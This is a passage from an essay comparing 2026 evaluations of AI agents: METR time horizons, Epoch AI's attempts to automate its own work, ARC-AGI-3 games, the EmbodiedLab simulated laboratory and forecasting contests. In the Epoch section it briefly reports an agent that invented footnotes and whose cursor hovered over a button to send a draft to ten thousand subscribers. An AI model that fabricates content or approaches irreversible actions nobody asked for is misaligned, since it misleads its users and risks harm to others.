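*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it fails half the time. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because the best models fail too few of its current tasks. Newer models may therefore be much better than METR can currently measure.

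A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for two days, because it would fail half of such tasks, and few employers would accept that. Horizons vary a lot between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent has to look at a screen and click. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon would become 3 to 7.5 minutes. The RLI data show no such horizon, because success doesn't fall as tasks get longer.

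### Work that nobody has prepared for a test

Researchers at Epoch AI have tried getting agents to do the researchers' jobs. Anson Ho made the first attempt in February 2026, with three tasks he or his colleagues had already done. He asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data, but after about forty comments the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.

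The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs into two publishing systems, which usually took Ho about two hours. One agent got stuck on copying and pasting. Another transferred the main text to the newsletter platform Substack but invented the footnotes. Its cursor also hovered over the button to send the draft to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho found this the dullest of the three tasks, and the agents were worst at it. He thought there was an even chance that AI would manage all three by early 2029.

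Epoch repeated the experiment on a larger scale that autumn, with six models and 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each scoring 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that AI can "not yet" automate Epoch. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

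An average of about 65% could mean that an agent did seven of the 11 tasks perfectly and the rest not at all, or that it did two-thirds of every task. Doing two-thirds of every task would save Epoch much less work, because somebody would have to find and fix the remaining third each time, as Ho discovered with his article.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 77.4% when partly finished work earns credit, but it passes only 56 of the tasks (45.9%), four more than GPT-6 Astra.

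Epoch's tests are more realistic than most benchmarks because the agent has to gather context and use the same systems as the staff. But the tests are small and cover one research organisation, whose employees judge work that might replace their own. These employees may apply stricter standards than a client who has never seen the human version.

Research is even more open-ended, because the worker has to decide what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers not yet published, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

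Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The authors had also spent a long time on their own answers, and may have been hard to persuade that a different approach was good enough. Even so, the result fits Epoch's experience. The agents could do a lot of technical work, but the finished product fell short of satisfying someone who knew the subject. It is much easier for an agent to check whether a program runs than whether an experiment was worth doing.

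### Games without instructions

Office work and research draw on skills that models have read about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to test how well an agent copes with something new. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few kinds of action, but isn't told what the actions do, what the objects are or how to win.

In a hypothetical game, one key moves a blue square, which gets stuck behind a wall. By trying things, the player finds that touching a yellow cell opens the wall, and that the level ends when the square reaches a corner. The next level adds a red cell that undoes the last move. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, then use them before the next complication appears.

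The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level the agent completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it gets (20/40)², or a quarter of the credit. It gets no extra credit for beating the baseline by a wide margin, so it can't use very efficient levels to make up for failed ones.

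At the release in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. An agent could score about 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on nearly two-thirds of the game and failing the rest. People have solved all of the environments, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, since many would need more actions than the baseline.

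These games directly test one claim against algorithms. Roli and colleagues imagined a robot that comes across facts about an engine block and can't tell which ones matter. A player of ARC-AGI-3 faces a simple version of that problem, and within six months of the release a program had become good at it. The games are unfamiliar to the agent, but unlike Savage's picnic they aren't open-ended, because their designers know every rule, the available actions are fixed, and nothing from outside can interrupt play.

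Some progress in more familiar games has been just as fast. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months. But players have written a great deal about that game, so this is weaker evidence of how well models cope with unfamiliar environments.

### Does the harness belong to the agent?

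When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage context, the part of the earlier history that the model can still see. OpenAI says the model has saturated the benchmark. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

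The lower score is better for comparing companies' models, because otherwise the comparison mixes models with software. Comparing AI agents with people is different, because a person uses her own memory in the game and it counts towards her result. An agent's memory is partly in its harness, and a model without one can forget what it learned on the first level by the time it reaches the fifth. It seems arbitrary to count an agent's weights as part of the agent but not the software that keeps its notes.

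A good objection to counting every harness, though, is that an engineer who has studied the games could write a program that tells the model to look for walls, keys and corners. The agent would then succeed partly because a person had already examined the environment, which is the part of the work the test is meant to measure.

So the harness should count if it is general. Researchers could test this by keeping it unchanged and giving the agent environments that its designers have never seen. If OpenAI's features help just as much there, 99.9% is the better measure of the agent, and 62.7% shows how the model performs with a poor memory. If they help only in games like these, 62.7% is the better measure. RLI follows the more generous rule of counting the harness, since it runs each company's models in that company's own coding software, with some additions. Harnesses also made a large difference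 in the simulated online shop.

Neither score could have been predicted from the March results. Agents exceeded 0.50% within half a year with either harness, so that score did not mark a permanent limit on AI.

### Finding things out with a robot arm

An action in ARC-AGI-3 always has the same effect, but in the physical world a grasp can slip. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, built a simulated laboratory where agents must discover hidden facts by handling equipment. Its 35 experiments cover mechanics, electricity, optics, heat and chemistry. The agent controls a robot arm, sees through three cameras and gets a goal but no procedure. In one experiment, it has to find the concentration of an acid by adding another liquid and reading a pH meter.

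The hidden values change in every run, so the agent can't recall an answer. It can submit only one result, which must lie within a set tolerance. An agent that gave the best single guess without experimenting would be within the tolerance about 4% of the time on average. The agent must also support its answer with readings it took, and put back any equipment it moved.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a success rate of 41.4%. GPT-6 Astra reached 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol 25.7%, while the other four agents scored 8.6% or less. Gao and colleagues compare the agents with one another and show that a reference program can solve the tasks, but they give no human score. A trained student could presumably do many of these experiments by hand but might do badly if she had to move a robot arm by typing the angle of each joint, so anyone designing a fair human test would have to decide which kind of control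 to give her.

To find out what held the agents back, the researchers took over parts of the work in five of the experiments.

| What the agent had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the method, move the arm and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Move the arm and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
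| Read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The agents did much better when the equipment was moved for them, but not when they were given a method and formulas. They already knew how to investigate the problem but had trouble handling the equipment. Most failures came from grasps that slipped, parts that tipped over and arms that knocked into things. Perfect information about depth and obstacles made little difference, because it doesn't include how to hold a beaker.

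In the last row, surprisingly, agents with a written method did worse than agents that planned for themselves, though with only five experiments the drop may be partly chance. Gao and colleagues found that the agents with a method followed its steps without adapting to what was happening. For example, they read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. Savage's proverb about crossing bridges is advice against this kind of mistake.

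Five of the 35 experiments had no single right answer. The agent had to build the best thing the equipment allowed, such as a bridge that could carry the heaviest load. The equipment differed from the textbook in hidden ways, so the agent needed to test a design and try again. In 80% of the runs, agents tested at most one design. Many never tested a design of their own because they couldn't assemble one. But in 51% of the unsuccessful runs that agents ended themselves, they still had more than a third of their budget left.

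A simulation can't show how an agent would cope in a real room, and household benchmarks such as BEHAVIOR-1K are simulated too. There are some results from physical robots. In WetRobo, a September 2026 project that Gao and colleagues cite, AI coding agents adapted a robot kit to several real biology laboratories and carried out laboratory procedures. The result is relevant to unprepared workplaces because these were working laboratories, not sets built for a test. But the kit's users choose the robot and the procedure, and a laboratory bench is tidier than most kitchens. WetRobo therefore shows that an agent can get a physical robot working in a new place, but doesn't establish that it could do a technician's job there.

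### Forecasting single events

Savage's theory requires agents to assign probabilities, and critics doubt that anyone can assign sensible ones to events that happen only once. Forecasting contests test this directly. Entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup give probabilities for real events, such as a government falling by a certain date, and can revise them as news arrives. In 2026 an AI system won one of these cups against human forecasters.

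Metaculus, the website that runs the contest, rewards forecasters for giving more probability than others to what happens. It compares the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.8 and another gives it 0.7. If the event happens, the first gains ln 0.8 − ln 0.7, or about 0.13, on the second. If it doesn't, the first loses ln 0.3 − ln 0.2, or about 0.41. Exaggerating can therefore lose a forecaster more than it gains, and forecasters do best on average if they state the probability they believe.

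One win could still owe a lot to luck. Suppose a contest asks about 40 unrelated events, each with an 80% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster who says 0.8 every time will beat a rival who says 0.7 every time in only about 73% of such contests. With many entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky. A series of high places over several seasons would be much better evidence of skill than a single win.

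The result nevertheless counts against the view that AI is useless outside small worlds. No one could list every way a government might fall, and there are no long records of the same event, as there are for dice. The likely explanation is the exception Binmore allowed, in which an agent reuses priors that worked on similar problems. A language model has been trained on text about many governments, and some of what it learned seems to carry over to new cases.

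Forecasting leaves out an important part of a large-world decision, which is working out what to ask. In a contest, someone else has already written the question, with two or more named outcomes and a date, and this turns a piece of the large world into a fairly small one. A good forecast of whether the council would close the road would have helped the café owner, but it never occurred to her to ask. Forecasters also don't have to act on their answers, so they never have to decide what to do when a forecast turns out to be wrong.

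### The results side by side

The percentages below can't be ranked against each other, because a "success" ranges from winning a judge's preference to reading a dial correctly.

| Setting | Best agent | Human level | Date | How open is the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (GDPval) | GPT-5.2 Pro: wins or ties 74% of comparisons | About even; experts preferred the professional's work in 26% | February 2026 | Closed: the brief supplies or points to what is needed |
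| Mostly software tasks (METR) | Claude Mythos Preview: succeeds half the time at tasks of at least 16 hours | Hours are those of skilled people | May 2026 | Mostly closed |
| Freelance projects (RLI) | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% | A professional's finished work is the pass mark | Mid-2026 | Partly closed: whole projects, but with a fixed brief |
| Unpublished research questions | Claude Opus 4.8: neither of two results accepted | The original authors' own papers | July 2026 | Open: the agent must decide what would answer the question |
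| Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's context features | People have solved every environment | September 2026 | Unfamiliar, but with fixed rules |
| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% on average | The standard for Epoch's staff, which the agents did not meet | October 2026 | Fairly open: the agent must gather context |
| Simulated laboratory (EmbodiedLab) | Claude Opus 5.5: 41.4% | No human score | October 2026 | Partly open: hidden facts and no procedure, but a fixed goal |
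| Forecasting (Metaculus Cup) | An AI system: first place in one season | The human entrants | 2026 | Open events, but fixed questions |
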